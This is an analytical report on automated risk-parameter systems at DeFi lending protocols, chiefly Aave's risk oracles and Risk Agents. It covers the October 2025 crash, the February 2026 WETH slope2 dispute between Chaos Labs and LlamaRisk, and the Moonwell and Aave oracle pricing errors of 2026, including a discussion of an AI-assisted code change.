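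These limits restrict how fast a parameter can change but set no ceiling on its final value, a weakness Auto.gov's step limit shared. Anyone who wanted to stop such a climb would have had to notice it within days. Aave later reduced the automatic slope2 step to 2 points for stablecoins and 1.5 for WETH, according to *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*. This lowers the weekly maximum to 42 points for stablecoins and 31.5 for WETH.

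### Five risk oracles

By November 2025 Aave had approved five kinds of risk oracle, which Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* lists:

| Risk oracle | What it sets |
|---|---|
| Caps | Supply and borrow caps |
| WETH rate | Slope1 for WETH on Prime |
| Slope2 | Slope2 for stablecoins and WETH, in response to sudden shortages of funds |
| Pendle PT | LTV, liquidation threshold, liquidation bonus and discount rate for principal tokens |
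| CAPO | Two of the numbers behind Aave's cap on how fast a yield-bearing token's price may grow |

Chaos Labs was still preparing the CAPO oracle at the time.

The Pendle oracle had the most direct effect on borrowers. Pendle is a protocol that splits a yield-bearing token into its future interest and a principal token, or PT, which the holder can redeem for the underlying asset on a fixed date. Until then a PT trades at a discount. Aave prices it as

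PT price = price of underlying asset × (1 − years to maturity × discount rate)

With six months left and a discount rate of 10%, a PT on a $1 token is worth $0.95. Raising the rate by one point, the most the automatic system allows every two days, lowers that to $0.945. Four such increases in a week would lower it to $0.93, enough to liquidate a borrower with a health factor of 1.02. The effect shrinks as maturity approaches. The oracle also loosened the collateral settings over time, because a PT's risk falls near maturity, and had a kill switch to stop lending if the price source failed or the token's market lost liquidity. In August 2025 the oracle covered PTs worth $4.2 billion.

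### Risk Agents

Each new use of a steward had needed its own copy of the contracts, and Chaos Labs and BGD Labs found it hard to track which stewards were active and under what limits. They proposed replacing the copies with one system, the Risk Agents. Token holders approved the proposal with 687,000 votes in voting that ended on November 25, 2025.

On each network, a central contract called the hub reads recommendations from the risk oracles and runs the checks that apply to every recommendation. Chaos Labs' *Chaos Agents* documents four: the circuit breaker is not active, the recommendation has not expired, nobody has executed it before, and enough time has passed since the last update. The hub then calls a Risk Agent, a small contract for one type of setting, such as caps. A Risk Agent is not a language model and makes no decisions of its own. It checks the size of the change and writes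 the new value into Aave. Agents share some checks through separate modules, including a range module that stores the maximum change for each setting and, if necessary, each token.

Every agent holds the same Aave permission, RISK_ADMIN, so the restriction that keeps a cap agent from changing interest rates is in the agent's own code. Two security firms, Zellic and Hexens, audited that code.

Aave's governance contract, which carries out the results of votes, owns the hub, administers the agents and controls the ranges. It alone can upgrade the hub, disable an agent or take away its permission. LlamaRisk confirmed with Chaos Labs before the vote that no smaller group would hold these powers. A risk firm therefore cannot loosen its own limits. But disabling a faulty agent also requires a vote, while the slope2 agent could act every eight hours. In an emergency, Aave's Guardian, a group of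 keyholders, could still freeze a whole market.

The hub and the agents are open source under the MIT license, so other risk firms can reuse them. The models that produced the recommendations ran in Chaos Labs' cloud and were not part of the release. Chaos Labs described its methods on the forum and showed every update on a public dashboard, so outsiders could confirm that a change was within the limits, but they could not rerun the model to judge whether the change was good. The firm's documentation lists its risk oracle as a source that requires "significant trust" and describes the on-chain checks as a way to reduce the trust needed.

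### How much work the stewards did

When Chaos Labs asked for an early renewal in June 2025, it reported more than 1,100 automatic and manual updates through the stewards since November 2024. They included 226 changes to supply caps, 203 to borrow caps and 572 to interest-rate curves. Gauntlet made 102 changes in its first few months in 2021, when each batch needed a vote. By June 2025, risk oracles covered more than $5 billion of deposits, about a fifth of Aave's total. Token holders approved a fee of $3 million a year, up from $2 million, with 98.3% in favor.

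Chaos Labs' monthly reports, from *October 2025* (2025) to *February 2026* (2026), give the automatic updates by type:

| Month | Caps | Slope2 | Pendle PTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 57 | 2 | Not reported |
| November 2025 | 55 | More than 60 | Not reported |
| December 2025 | 60 | 22 | 144 |
| January 2026 | 33 | 8 | 159 |
| February 2026 | 34 | 29 | 179 |

Most of the work was thus routine adjustment of PTs as they neared maturity. The exception was November, when Chaos Labs counted 60 slope2 updates for WETH on the Linea network alone, two-thirds of the maximum of 90 that the eight-hour wait between updates allowed.

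These counts measure the labor saved by not writing a proposal for each change, not the accuracy of the settings. Chaos Labs said the oracles worked as intended, but in those statements it did not compare the results with what the old settings would have produced.

### A narrower version at Venus

Venus hired the same risk firm, Chaos Labs, but delegated less. According to Venus Protocol, its steward can change only supply and borrow caps, within limits that token holders set, and cannot alter interest-rate models or list new tokens. A bot picks up Chaos Labs' recommendations, and the contracts apply them if they pass the checks. Venus also planned a waiting period for more important updates, during which its community could challenge or veto them.

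Aave's automatic updates had no such period. Aave argued that a small enough step does no harm before someone can react, which is reasonable for a single cap change but weaker for a series of slope2 increases. Venus's approach lets people review every important change, but it sacrifices the speed that automation is supposed to provide.

### October 10, 2025

The first large test came on October 10, 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell more than 12% and ether about 20% within 30 minutes, and many smaller tokens lost over half their value in ten minutes, according to Chaos Labs (2025).

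Liquidators seized about $180 million of collateral on Aave. The DAO received $1 million of the roughly $10 million in liquidation bonuses, and another $1 million from auctions of the right to liquidate immediately after a price update. Chaos Labs counted about $500,000 in existing and expected bad debt, which left the DAO a net profit of $1.5 million. Venus is a smaller protocol, but the firm reported nearly three times as much bad debt there, about $1.38 million, though liquidation income exceeded that loss too.

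Automatic parameter changes had little to do with Aave's result. Chaos Labs' account of the crash doesn't mention any. The slope2 oracle, which the firm had designed for sudden shortages of funds, made its only two October updates on the 26th, sixteen days after the crash. Even if it had acted in time, raising the yearly rate by one step of 4 percentage points costs a borrower only about 0.01% a day, too little to matter when their collateral is falling 20% in half an hour. Changes to caps don't affect existing loans, and no automatic system set caps on the main Ethereum market.

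In an earlier crash, in early February 2025, Aave processed more than $200 million of liquidations with no bad debt, as Chaos Labs (2025) reported at the time. That wave of liquidations was larger, and the only automatic setting then was the WETH rate on Prime. The price falls were not identical, so this doesn't prove that automation made things worse, but it is strong evidence that the protocol could get through such a day without the later automation.

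Settings people had chosen beforehand and competition among liquidators explain the outcome better. Blockworks pointed out that most small tokens were not eligible as collateral on Aave. *Signals and Spoils*, by Sevim and Ferreira Torres (2026), found 2,986 Aave liquidations that day on four networks. On Base alone, 53 liquidators were active, whereas MakerDAO had only about four bidders in March 2020. On Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, 57% of liquidators were speculating, sending many copies of the same transaction before a price update arrived in the hope that one would land just after it. This clogs the networks but also means loans rarely wait long to be liquidated.

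Most of the bad debt came from loans of CRV and ENS, two thinly traded tokens, backed by ether. Chaos Labs explained that one party had exploited price oracles that lagged behind the exchanges. If the oracle undervalues CRV by enough, a borrower can deposit ether, borrow CRV up to the limit, sell it for more than the ether is worth and never repay. At a threshold of 83%, this requires CRV to trade at least 20% above the oracle price. Eisenberg's trade three years earlier had exposed the same weakness in Aave's thresholds.

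The auctions for liquidation rights made the lag worse. They run on Ethereum through a special Chainlink price feed, which fell up to five blocks behind, about a minute. When the new prices arrived, the feeds for AAVE and LINK were off by 45% and 32%. The delay caused no further losses because prices soon rebounded, but Chaos Labs warned that a continued fall could have produced more bad debt. The auctions, which earned the DAO money and were outside the risk oracles' control, were the automated component that performed worst that day.

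Some borrowers thought Aave had treated them unfairly. One had 16,961 LINK liquidated to repay $157,266 of debt, which implies an oracle price of about $9.92 after the 7% liquidation bonus. He wrote that LINK had never traded below $10 on the exchanges he checked, and asked for a refund. Another user posted a Binance chart showing a low of $7.90 and told him nothing could be done. The borrower's health factor had probably fallen below 0.95, so the usual rule that only half the debt can be liquidated at once did not apply.

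Chaos Labs' main response was to propose removing rarely used volatile tokens from Aave, because they earned very little relative to their risk. People still decided by vote which tokens to accept.

### The price of USDe

Another human decision protected borrowers who used USDe, a dollar token from the company Ethena. Aave valued USDe at the price of USDT, a larger stablecoin, rather than at its price on any exchange. The Defiant (2025) reported that USDe fell to $0.6567 on Binance but stayed close to a dollar on the Curve exchange. Aave's roughly $1 billion of USDe deposits stayed in place.

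LlamaRisk's *When Pricing Breaks* (2025) credited this choice with preventing potentially billions of dollars of liquidations on Aave, but LlamaRisk's own data suggests a smaller benefit. Chainlink's market price for USDe, the obvious alternative, moved by at most 0.65%, which would have liquidated only borrowers with health factors below about 1.007. A feed from Pyth, another provider, was off by 4.3%, which would have hurt many loopers. The fixed price was useful protection against a bad feed, but a good market feed would probably have been enough that day.

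Fixing the price also moves risk from borrowers to the protocol. If USDe lost its backing and its real value fell to $0.60, anyone could buy it at that price, deposit it at a value of $1, borrow $0.94 and keep the $0.34 difference, much as two accounts had done with LUNA at Venus. Two weeks after the crash, LlamaRisk calculated that Aave's supply caps left room for about $5.5 billion of such loans against USDe and related tokens. The only protection was that the Guardian's keyholders could notice the problem, agree to act and freeze the market by hand.

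In *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* (2025), LlamaRisk proposed automating both the freeze and the pricing. The market would freeze if the stablecoins behind USDe fell below $0.99, if Ethena's redemption fund stayed short for 50 blocks (about ten minutes), or if a report showed that USDe was less than fully backed. If the redemption fund ran short, Aave would also gradually shift to pricing USDe at its market price.

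In the same thread, Chaos Labs objected to switching to market prices. If a large exchange failed, Ethena might need its cash elsewhere and leave the redemption fund short for some hours, even though USDe was still fully backed. Aave would then switch just when the failure had distorted market prices, and liquidate borrowers over a temporary problem. This had nearly happened in February 2025, when hackers robbed the exchange Bybit and Chainlink's USDe price dipped to $0.977.

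The firms disagreed less than their tone suggested. Chaos Labs' own plan would also halt the markets if the redemption fund stayed short for too long. They mainly disagreed about whether to value collateral after the halt at a slowly adjusting market price or at the amount Aave could recover by redeeming USDe with Ethena. Chaos Labs had the better argument if the outage was short. But if the backing was gone, waiting for the final recovery figure would leave Aave with bad loans it could not yet measure.

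Chaos Labs also claimed to be Aave's exclusive provider of risk oracles and warned that a second firm's automatic triggers would conflict with its own. Both firms had a commercial interest in the outcome, since LlamaRisk wanted to build the new system. Under Chaos Labs' reading, LlamaRisk could criticize an automatic update on the forum but could not stop it.

A 2026 proposal, *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, would have made each manual change wait one day, during which LlamaRisk or the Guardian could cancel it. The proposal left a similar delay for automatic updates to a later step because those updates needed to take effect faster.

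## February 2026: An interest-rate controller under stress on Aave

Of Aave's automatic systems, the slope2 oracle could change its setting the most in a week. Its first serious test came in February 2026, when depositors withdrew hundreds of thousands of ether from Aave's main Ethereum market. Slope2 for WETH stayed between 6.5% and 9.75% throughout, and the oracle's first change during the shortage lowered it. LlamaRisk and Chaos Labs then argued publicly about whether the oracle had done what token holders approved.

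### The case against a fixed slope2

In August 2025, Chaos Labs, in *[ARFC] Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles*, argued that a fixed curve makes sudden withdrawals worse. Suppose WETH has a kink of 92%, a slope1 of 2.35% and a slope2 of 20%, the value Aave used at the time. If borrowers owe 88 of every 100 WETH deposited, they pay about 2.2% a year. If one depositor then withdraws 10 of the 100 WETH, utilization jumps to 97.8% and the rate to 16.8%, although borrowers still owe the same 88 WETH.

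Loopers can't afford a high borrowing rate for long. Chaos Labs put their typical leverage at five to ten times and their profit margin at 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. To repay, many must sell staked ether, which pushes its price down against ether. The high rate also attracts new depositors, but they arrive more slowly. A large depositor can profit by withdrawing part of a deposit and earning the higher rate on the rest.

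### The rule that token holders approved

Chaos Labs' remedy was to start with a low slope2 and raise it for as long as the shortage lasted. The rule has two parts:

- above the kink: new slope2 = old slope2 × exp(k × φ × Δt)
- at or below the kink: new slope2 = old slope2 × exp(−λ × Δt)

Δt is the time since the last step, k sets how fast slope2 grows, and λ sets how fast it decays. φ is the overshoot, the share of the distance between the kink and 100% that utilization has covered:

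φ = (utilization − kink) / (1 − kink)

The result must stay between a floor and a ceiling.

Chaos Labs had not disclosed the values of k and λ, so this example uses invented constants: k is 0.05 per hour, λ is 0.03 per hour, the floor is 8%, and each step lasts eight hours. The kink is 92%, slope1 is 2.35%, and slope2 starts at 8%.

| Step | Utilization | Overshoot | New slope2 | Borrowing rate |
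|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.5 | 8% × exp(0.2) = 9.77% | 7.24% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.75 | 9.77% × exp(0.3) = 13.19% | 12.24% |
| 3 | 90% | 0 | 13.19% × exp(−0.24) = 10.38% | 2.30% |

With the fixed slope2 of 20%, borrowers would have paid 12.35% once utilization reached 96%. The new rule gives them some time to repay, but if utilization had stayed at 98%, slope2 would have passed 20% two steps later. After two more calm steps, the formula would give a slope2 of 6.42%, but the floor would hold it at 8%.

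Chaos Labs planned to choose k and λ by first discarding any values that left depositors with too much risk of bad debt in simulations, then picking from the rest those that kept borrowers' rates lowest and steadiest. It gave 80% a year as an example of a ceiling on the borrowing rate. Aave DAO approved the proposal in a vote that ended on August 29, 2025, with about 861,400 AAVE in favor and 3 against.

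The text they voted on contained no floor for WETH. In a later forum post, Chaos Labs set slope2 at 8% and explained that the design "initially sets slope2 to its minimum value in each market." The firm also wrote on its website, in *Introducing the Aave Slope2 Risk Oracle*, that after a shortage slope2 "automatically decays back to its baseline."

### Two weeks in February

In early February, before the shortage, the market's utilization was already fairly close to the kink, at 85–88%, and borrowers paid about 2.2%. On January 16, three weeks before the shortage, Chaos Labs' *WETH Interest Rate Adjustment on Aave V3* (2026) had recommended lowering the rate at the kink to 2.35% to encourage borrowing.

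Then ether's price fell and a large borrower, Trend Research, had to unwind a position backed by more than 600,000 WETH, according to Chaos Labs' *Adjust WETH Interest Rate Curve on Aave V3* (2026). This collateral had been part of the pool that loopers borrowed from. Most loopers kept their loans, so utilization rose.

LlamaRisk's *Retro*, a retrospective published on February 18, reconstructs the next days from blockchain data:

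| Time (UTC) | Utilization | Slope2 | Borrowing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6, 07:00 | 92.53% | 8% | 2.88% |
| February 6, 13:00 | 95.42% | 6.5%, just cut | 5.13% |
| February 14, 23:00 | 99.76% | 6.73% | 8.91% |
| February 15, 02:00 | 99.85% | 6.73% | 9.01% |

Utilization passed the 92% kink on the morning of February 6. Under the approved rule, the next update should have raised slope2. Instead, six hours later, the oracle lowered it from 8% to 6.5% and left it there for 14 hours. The oracle then raised slope2 to 8.36% early on February 7 and to 9.75% at 11:00, 28 hours after utilization passed the kink.

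Four hours after that, Chaos Labs used the manual steward to raise the kink from 92% to 94% and slope1 from 2.35% to 2.45%. Utilization was 93.82%, so the change put the market back below the kink. By the formula, the borrowing rate fell from about 4.6% to 2.45%. This one manual change removed the pressure that the oracle had taken more than a day to build up. Chaos Labs described it as temporary relief for borrowers during exceptional stress.

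Utilization settled below the new kink around February 10. Slope2 stayed at 9.75% for 97 hours, then fell in steps to below 8% on February 12 and 6.73% on February 13. LlamaRisk counted 125 consecutive hours below 8%, but the start and end times it gives are 101 hours apart.

Utilization crossed the kink again on the afternoon of February 14. At 23:33 one address withdrew 69,378 WETH, worth about $139 million, in a single transaction, seven hours after another large withdrawal. By 02:00 only $1.50 of every $1,000 deposited was available for withdrawal. The borrowing rate was

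2.45% + 6.73% × (99.85 − 94) / (100 − 94) = 9.01%

With slope2 at 6.73%, the borrow rate could not have gone above 9.18% (2.45% + 6.73%), even at full utilization. The maximum would have been 10.45% with slope2 at 8%, and 22.45% with the old 20%. The oracle did not change slope2 until 10:00 on February 16, 43 hours after utilization crossed the kink, when it raised it to 9.15%. It raised slope2 again the next day, to 9.67%. Utilization was still above 94% when LlamaRisk's data ended on February 17.

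### Chaos Labs' explanation

Chaos Labs replied on the forum that the oracle had worked as intended. It said the 8% was an initial calibration that it could change, like any other setting, within the steward's limits. It called the cut to 6.5% a "deliberate decision." New stakers were waiting more than 60 days for their ether to start earning, which lowered the yield on liquid staking tokens. Loopers were already struggling, and Chaos Labs thought a higher rate would drive them out without making any loan safer.

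Chaos Labs attributed the 97 hours without a change partly to a rule in its software that suppresses very small updates. It said its algorithm had slowed the growth of slope2 on the night of February 14 because even modest rate increases could have set off a wave of exits while the staking queue was congested. Chaos Labs described the same policy sometimes as a choice and sometimes as the algorithm's result, so it is unclear how much its staff intervened.

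As evidence of success, Chaos Labs reported that more than 600,000 ETH of deposits had left since February 2, while borrowers had reduced their ether debt by only about 340,000 ETH. It also reported that the shortage had caused no bad debt in the pool and that liquid staking tokens had stayed close to their normal value.

### Did the low rates help?

The result was acceptable for borrowers and the protocol but less good for depositors. Chaos Labs counts the gap of 260,000 ETH between withdrawals and repayments as an orderly adjustment, but that ether came out of the pool's reserve for withdrawals, which is why the reserve ran out. Chaos Labs estimated that raising the kink accounted for only about 62,000 ETH of extra room, which was less than the single withdrawal late on February 14.

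An empty pool also makes liquidation harder. A liquidator who seizes WETH from a drained pool receives only a receipt token and must wait to exchange it for ether, according to the *rsETH Incident Report* (2026), which Aave service providers wrote when WETH ran out again in April 2026. This ties up the liquidator's money and slows further liquidations. Avoiding bad debt in February therefore depended partly on ether's price not crashing while the pool was empty.

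It is harder to say whether a steeper curve would have refilled the pool. LlamaRisk thought the shortage had lasted longer than it would have under the old settings, but its retrospective doesn't estimate how users would have responded. Its earlier research gives some reason to doubt that a steeper curve would have worked. In the August 2025 forum discussion, LlamaRisk had argued that borrowers tolerate rising rates until their strategy is no longer profitable, and then many leave at once. For WETH, the main threshold was 4%, above which borrowers repaid an extra 4,013 WETH an hour. Crossing 6.5% had no statistically significant further effect.

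The rate was already above 4% after the first hours of the shortage, so most of the rate-sensitive borrowers should have been leaving anyway. Even at that pace, borrowers would have needed 17 hours to repay as much as the one large withdrawal had removed. However, LlamaRisk's data covered only June to August 2025, and LlamaRisk warned that these thresholds move with market conditions.

Leaving can also cost a looper more than waiting. When staking pays 2.5%, a tenfold looper loses about 0.15% of their own money per day at the actual peak rate of 9.01%. With the old slope2, the rate would have been about 22% and the daily loss 0.47%. To leave, the looper must sell staked ether worth nine times their own money, which costs 4.5% of that money if staked ether trades 0.5% below ether. At either rate, someone who expects the shortage to pass in a few days would do better to wait. Interest alone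 would not liquidate them quickly either, since even at 22% a loan's health factor would take more than three months to fall from 1.06 to 1.

This calculation leaves out new depositors, and attracting them may be the stronger argument for a steep curve. *[ARFC] Improve Liquidity Buffer for USDC on Aave v3 Ethereum Core* (2026), a forum member's proposal from April, described a USDC pool that had been stuck at almost full utilization for four days. Slope2 was about 10%, and borrowers paid about 14%. Over the previous day, borrowers had repaid about $60 million and depositors had withdrawn it. The member proposed raising slope2 to 50%, mainly because a deposit rate of almost 50% should attract new money within hours. Several members objected that this would punish borrowers whose collateral was frozen after a hack and might set off liquidations.

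In the same week, the stewards did the opposite for WETH. With its pool at 100% utilization, they cut slope2 to 3% to keep borrowing rates sustainable. By then, LlamaRisk was one of the two signers needed for such a change. Circumstances differed from February's because many borrowers were stuck with a token that had lost part of its backing, but the reasoning was similar to what Chaos Labs had offered then.

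The low slope2 in February probably did little harm, but there is not much evidence that it prevented a wave of exits. The cut itself mattered even less. At 95.42% utilization, it lowered the borrowing rate from 5.77% to 5.13%, which saved a looper with tenfold leverage about 0.016% of their own money per day. Under the old 20% slope, the rate would have been 10.9%. Most of the difference between 10.9% and 5.13% came from starting the oracle at 8%.

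### Comparing the oracle with the approved text

Chaos Labs has a fair argument about the floor. The approved text lists floors among the values to recalibrate from market data, and the word "initially" in Chaos Labs's later post fits a starting value better than a permanent limit. But the same post calls 8% the "minimum value." Under the proposal, rate limits were to be "enforced mechanically, not heuristically," and LlamaRisk quotes a promise that slope2 would be "always clamped within predefined limits."

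The text also required a documented process for recalibration, with recorded inputs and decision criteria. Chaos Labs' reply to LlamaRisk cites no such record and compares the cut to the discretion that risk stewards had always used. The firm's forum post of February 7, one day after the cut, mentions that the oracle had already limited the sharpest rate spikes. This makes the later explanation more believable, since the firm was already describing lower rates as a benefit. The post does not mention a new floor.

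The formula would not have produced the February 6 cut even with a lower floor. A lower floor would have let Slope2 decay below 8%, but only once utilization was back under the kink. Utilization was 95.42% at the time, and at that level the formula only allows Slope2 to grow, so either a person reset the value or the software contained a rule that was not in the proposal.

The 43 hours without a change are also hard to explain. The overshoot reached 0.975, almost the largest possible, so the formula should have produced more than tiny changes unless k was very low. The steward's eight-hour wait had expired, because the last update was on February 13. For Chaos Labs' explanation to hold, the software must slow growth when staking queues are long, but the published formula has no term for this.

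On February 16, Chaos Labs also raised WETH's slope2 by hand from 8% to 14% on the Plasma network, where the oracle was not yet running. Chaos Labs' *Adjustment of Slope 2 on Aave V3 Plasma* (2026) made the change to approximate what the oracle would have done. The firm evidently thought its design could call for an increase that large. Slope2 on the main Ethereum market had reached only 9.15% that day, though conditions on Plasma may have been different.

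LlamaRisk in turn overstated what the oracle could have achieved. It suggested that if slope2 had been growing since 15:00 on February 14, the maximum rate would have been well above what the fixed settings allowed. But the steward permitted at most two updates of up to 4 points each before the peak at 02:00. Slope2 could have risen from 8% to 16% at most, for a maximum rate of 18.45%, still less than the old 22.45%. The formula would have produced a smaller increase, because utilization was only slightly above the kink for the first few hours.

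Even if Chaos Labs' judgment about loopers was reasonable, the oracle did not behave as described in the text that token holders approved. Token holders had voted for a rule meant to make rates predictable without manual resets. In February, the rates for borrowers and depositors depended on Chaos Labs' reading of the staking market.

### What outsiders could check

The updates that LlamaRisk singled out were all smaller than 4 points, so Aave's contracts accepted them. The contracts did not check whether the updates respected the floor, followed the growth formula or moved slope2 in the intended direction.

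LlamaRisk could tell from blockchain data that the pattern was odd, but not whether a bug, a staff decision or an unpublished rule had caused it. As a competitor, it had an interest in finding fault, but its main figures match the rate formula and anyone could recompute them.

Its retrospective made four requests:

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| A post-mortem with the actual parameter values, any manual interventions and the cause of the cut | Chaos Labs gave its reasons but no values |
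| A public registry of each oracle's internal parameters | Chaos Labs promised timely updates on parameters and algorithm changes |
| A formal study of how the steward's limits interact with a formula that assumes continuous growth | Chaos Labs described the effect in its reply, without a study |
| A review of whether a range of 6.5–9.75% was adequate | Chaos Labs defended the low rates in its reply |

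Another forum member repeated the request for a post-mortem, saying that even one or two pages with a timeline would be enough. In its activity report for the month, Chaos Labs counted 19 slope2 updates on Ethereum and described them as responses to utilization stress, but did not publish the parameters or revisit the dispute.

In March, after a different Chaos Labs oracle failed, LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* noted that outsiders still could not check the internal parameters or the code. In April, LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) added that the gaps it had found in the slope2 method had not been disclosed to other contractors or to Aave Labs, the protocol's main developer. By then Chaos Labs was leaving Aave, and under its exit plan it was to shut down the interest-rate oracles immediately, which left no live system for the requested study of their limits.

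The idea of a public registry survived. When LlamaRisk sought a new contract in May, it offered to build automation that the DAO would own. It also described an on-chain registry that already made the values from its pricing system for Aave's real-world-asset market publicly verifiable, and it planned to extend this approach to interest rates.

In May 2026, LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026) restored the WETH settings that had applied before the April hack, including a slope2 of 6%. This put the maximum borrowing rate at 8.35%, below the 9.18% that LlamaRisk had asked Chaos Labs to justify or correct. No new shortage tested the setting over the summer. TokenLogic's *WETH Interest Rate Adjustment* (2026) reported that utilization averaged 82.5% between June and late August, and proposed cutting slope1 to bring borrowers back.

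## February and March 2026: Two pricing errors that liquidated solvent borrowers

On February 15, 2026, the day Aave's WETH shortage peaked, a faulty price at Moonwell, a smaller lending protocol, let liquidators take collateral from borrowers who were in no danger of default. The same thing happened at Aave on March 10. Market prices were normal both times. Each error came from a change the protocol had just made to its own price oracle.

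### Moonwell: cbETH at $1.12

Moonwell runs on the Base, Optimism and Moonbeam networks and held about $90 million at the time. Its token holders had approved an upgrade, MIP-X43, with 99.1% in favor. It routed price feeds through new Chainlink contracts so that Moonwell could collect part of the profit liquidators make when a price update arrives, as Aave already did with its auctions. The upgrade took effect at 18:01 UTC.

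One of the feeds was for cbETH, Coinbase's liquid staking token, which was then worth about 1.12 ether. To get its dollar price, an oracle has to multiply two numbers:

cbETH in dollars = cbETH in ether × ether in dollars

Each cbETH was worth about $2,200, which is its exchange rate of about 1.12 ether multiplied by ether's price of about $1,964. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the new configuration used only the exchange rate, so Moonwell valued each cbETH at about $1.12.

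Suppose a borrower had deposited 5 cbETH, worth $11,000, and owed $6,000 in USDC. Moonwell now valued the collateral at $5.60, so a bot could take all five tokens by repaying at most $5.60 of the debt. The borrower still had the $6,000 from the loan, so they lost $5,000 overall. But they no longer had a reason to repay the other $5,994, which became bad debt. Bots seized 1,096 cbETH this way, worth $2.4 million. At the reported price, they repaid only about $1,200 of debt in exchange.

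The false price also let people borrow cbETH against very little collateral. At a loan-to-value limit of 80%, for example, $100 of USDC could have backed a loan of 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000. Of the $1.78 million of bad debt, $1.03 million was in cbETH, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account of the incident. The liquidated borrowers had cbETH as collateral and mostly owed other tokens, so this part probably came from people who borrowed cbETH at the false price. If so, they caused more of the bad debt than the liquidations did.

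Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the borrow cap to 0.01 cbETH. This stopped new borrowing at that price, but bots kept liquidating existing loans. Correcting the price required another proposal, with five days of voting and timelock that nobody could shorten. The delay was meant as a safeguard, but here it kept the wrong price in place. As on MakerDAO's call in March 2020, the people in charge could see the problem but had no authority to fix it.

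Moonwell published a recovery plan within days, subject to approval by token holders. According to a summary by MEXC, a crypto exchange, 181 borrowers had net losses of about $2.68 million between February 14 and 18. The plan would pay them $310,000 immediately from a treasury and $2.37 million over the next 12 months from future fees and the liquidation revenue that upgrades like MIP-X43 were meant to bring in. The Cryptonomist (2026) reported that Moonwell valued cbETH at a fixed $2,200 in the plan. At that price, the 1,096 cbETH in the first tally is worth $2.41 million, less than the stated loss, so the plan probably includes later liquidations.

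This was Moonwell's third loss from a faulty price in just over four months. It had taken on $1.7 million of bad debt in the crash of October 10 and $3.7 million on November 4, when a feed valued one wrsETH, another staked-ether token, at about 1.65 million ether. A check that rejects implausible prices would have prevented both the November and February losses.

### The language model's part

Public discussion of the Moonwell loss focused on who had written the code. An auditor known as Pashov pointed out that a core contributor had submitted the change with a note naming Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, as co-author. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor who first attributed the error to the model later softened his criticism. He said even senior developers could have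 made the same mistake and faulted Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough.

The public record fits this milder view. According to Rekt, the changes credited to Claude handled negative numbers, avoided deploying the same oracle twice, removed an unused import and added a test that the price was above zero. None of these caused the error, and it is not clear whether the model or a person chose the faulty configuration. But the model helped write the test for these prices, and that test accepts $1.12 as well as $2,200. GitHub's Copilot, an automated reviewer, left four comments on the change without catching the error, and the human reviewers and voters also missed it.

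Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy argued that an ordinary integration test, which runs new code together with the rest of the system, would catch this kind of error no matter who wrote the code. Moonwell had tests, but none checked whether a price was plausible. Ohtamaa also gave the change to Claude and asked which oracle address was wrong. Because his question implied that there was an error, the experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude would have found it unprompted.

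The tools may have contributed more by making it possible to produce so much code. Protos reported that the contributor's GitHub profile showed over 1,000 commits (saved code changes) in the previous week. Nobody can review changes carefully at that rate, although the profile doesn't show how many a model wrote. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the error to AI in its title but adds that a human could have made it.

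### How Aave caps the price of staked ether

Aave's error occurred in a safeguard. The value of wstETH rises by about 3% a year against ether, and Aave reads the current ratio from the blockchain. An attacker who could inflate that ratio, perhaps by donating tokens to the contract behind it, could borrow against value that doesn't exist. BGD Labs designed CAPO, the Correlated Asset Price Oracle, to limit this. It calculates the highest ratio that normal growth could have produced:

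cap = snapshot ratio × (1 + maximum yearly growth × years since the snapshot)

The snapshot ratio is a recorded past value, and the snapshot time is when the ratio had that value. Aave multiplies the price of ether by the current ratio or the cap, whichever is lower.

The cap loosened as the snapshot aged because Aave allowed wstETH a maximum growth of 9.68% a year, about three times its real growth. Chaos Labs (2025), in *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, calculated that an attacker could by then have raised the ratio by 9% before reaching the cap. With a new snapshot every month, the gap between the cap and the real ratio would stay around 0.7%. The firm therefore proposed that its risk oracle renew the snapshots automatically, using the ratio from at least a week earlier so that a brief manipulation could not become the new baseline.

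LlamaRisk supported the proposal, and token holders approved it in July 2025 with 778,000 votes. LlamaRisk warned that if the growth limit lagged behind a token's real yield, the cap would be too low and would undervalue collateral. But the harm it described was reduced borrowing power, not liquidation.

The proposal allowed the snapshot ratio to change by 5% every 14 days. When the system went live on 14 tokens, the limit was 3% every three days. *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*, which activated the system, lists one limit for the ratio and another for the maximum growth, but none for the snapshot time.

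### The first update

Aave activated the CAPO Risk Agent on March 10, 2026. The agent made its first update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC.

Nobody had updated the wstETH snapshot for more than a year, so the recorded ratio was still 1.1572. Chaos Labs' software calculated that it should be 1.2282, the true value a week earlier. That was an increase of 6.1%, but the contract allowed at most 3%, so the software sent the largest permitted value, 1.1919. However, it paired that value with the timestamp for 1.2282.

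| | Before the update | Intended | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ratio | 1.1572 | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Snapshot time | Over a year old | March 3 | March 3 |
| Cap on March 10 | At least 1.27 | About 1.230 | 1.1939 |

The true ratio on March 10 was about 1.2288. The new settings implied that wstETH had been worth 1.1919 a week earlier and could have grown by at most about 0.17% since. That fits a maximum yearly growth of about 8.7%, so the update probably also cut the old limit of 9.68% by the permitted tenth. The resulting cap was below the true ratio, and Aave used the cap.

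Either change would have been harmless without the other. If the old snapshot time had stayed, the cap would have been well above 1.2288. If the ratio had reached 1.2282, the cap would have been about 1.230. The stricter limit on the ratio also made the error worse. Under the 5% limit in the original proposal, the same mistake would have lowered the price by about 1%. Without intervention, the error would probably have lasted three days, until the next permitted increase raised the cap above the true ratio again.

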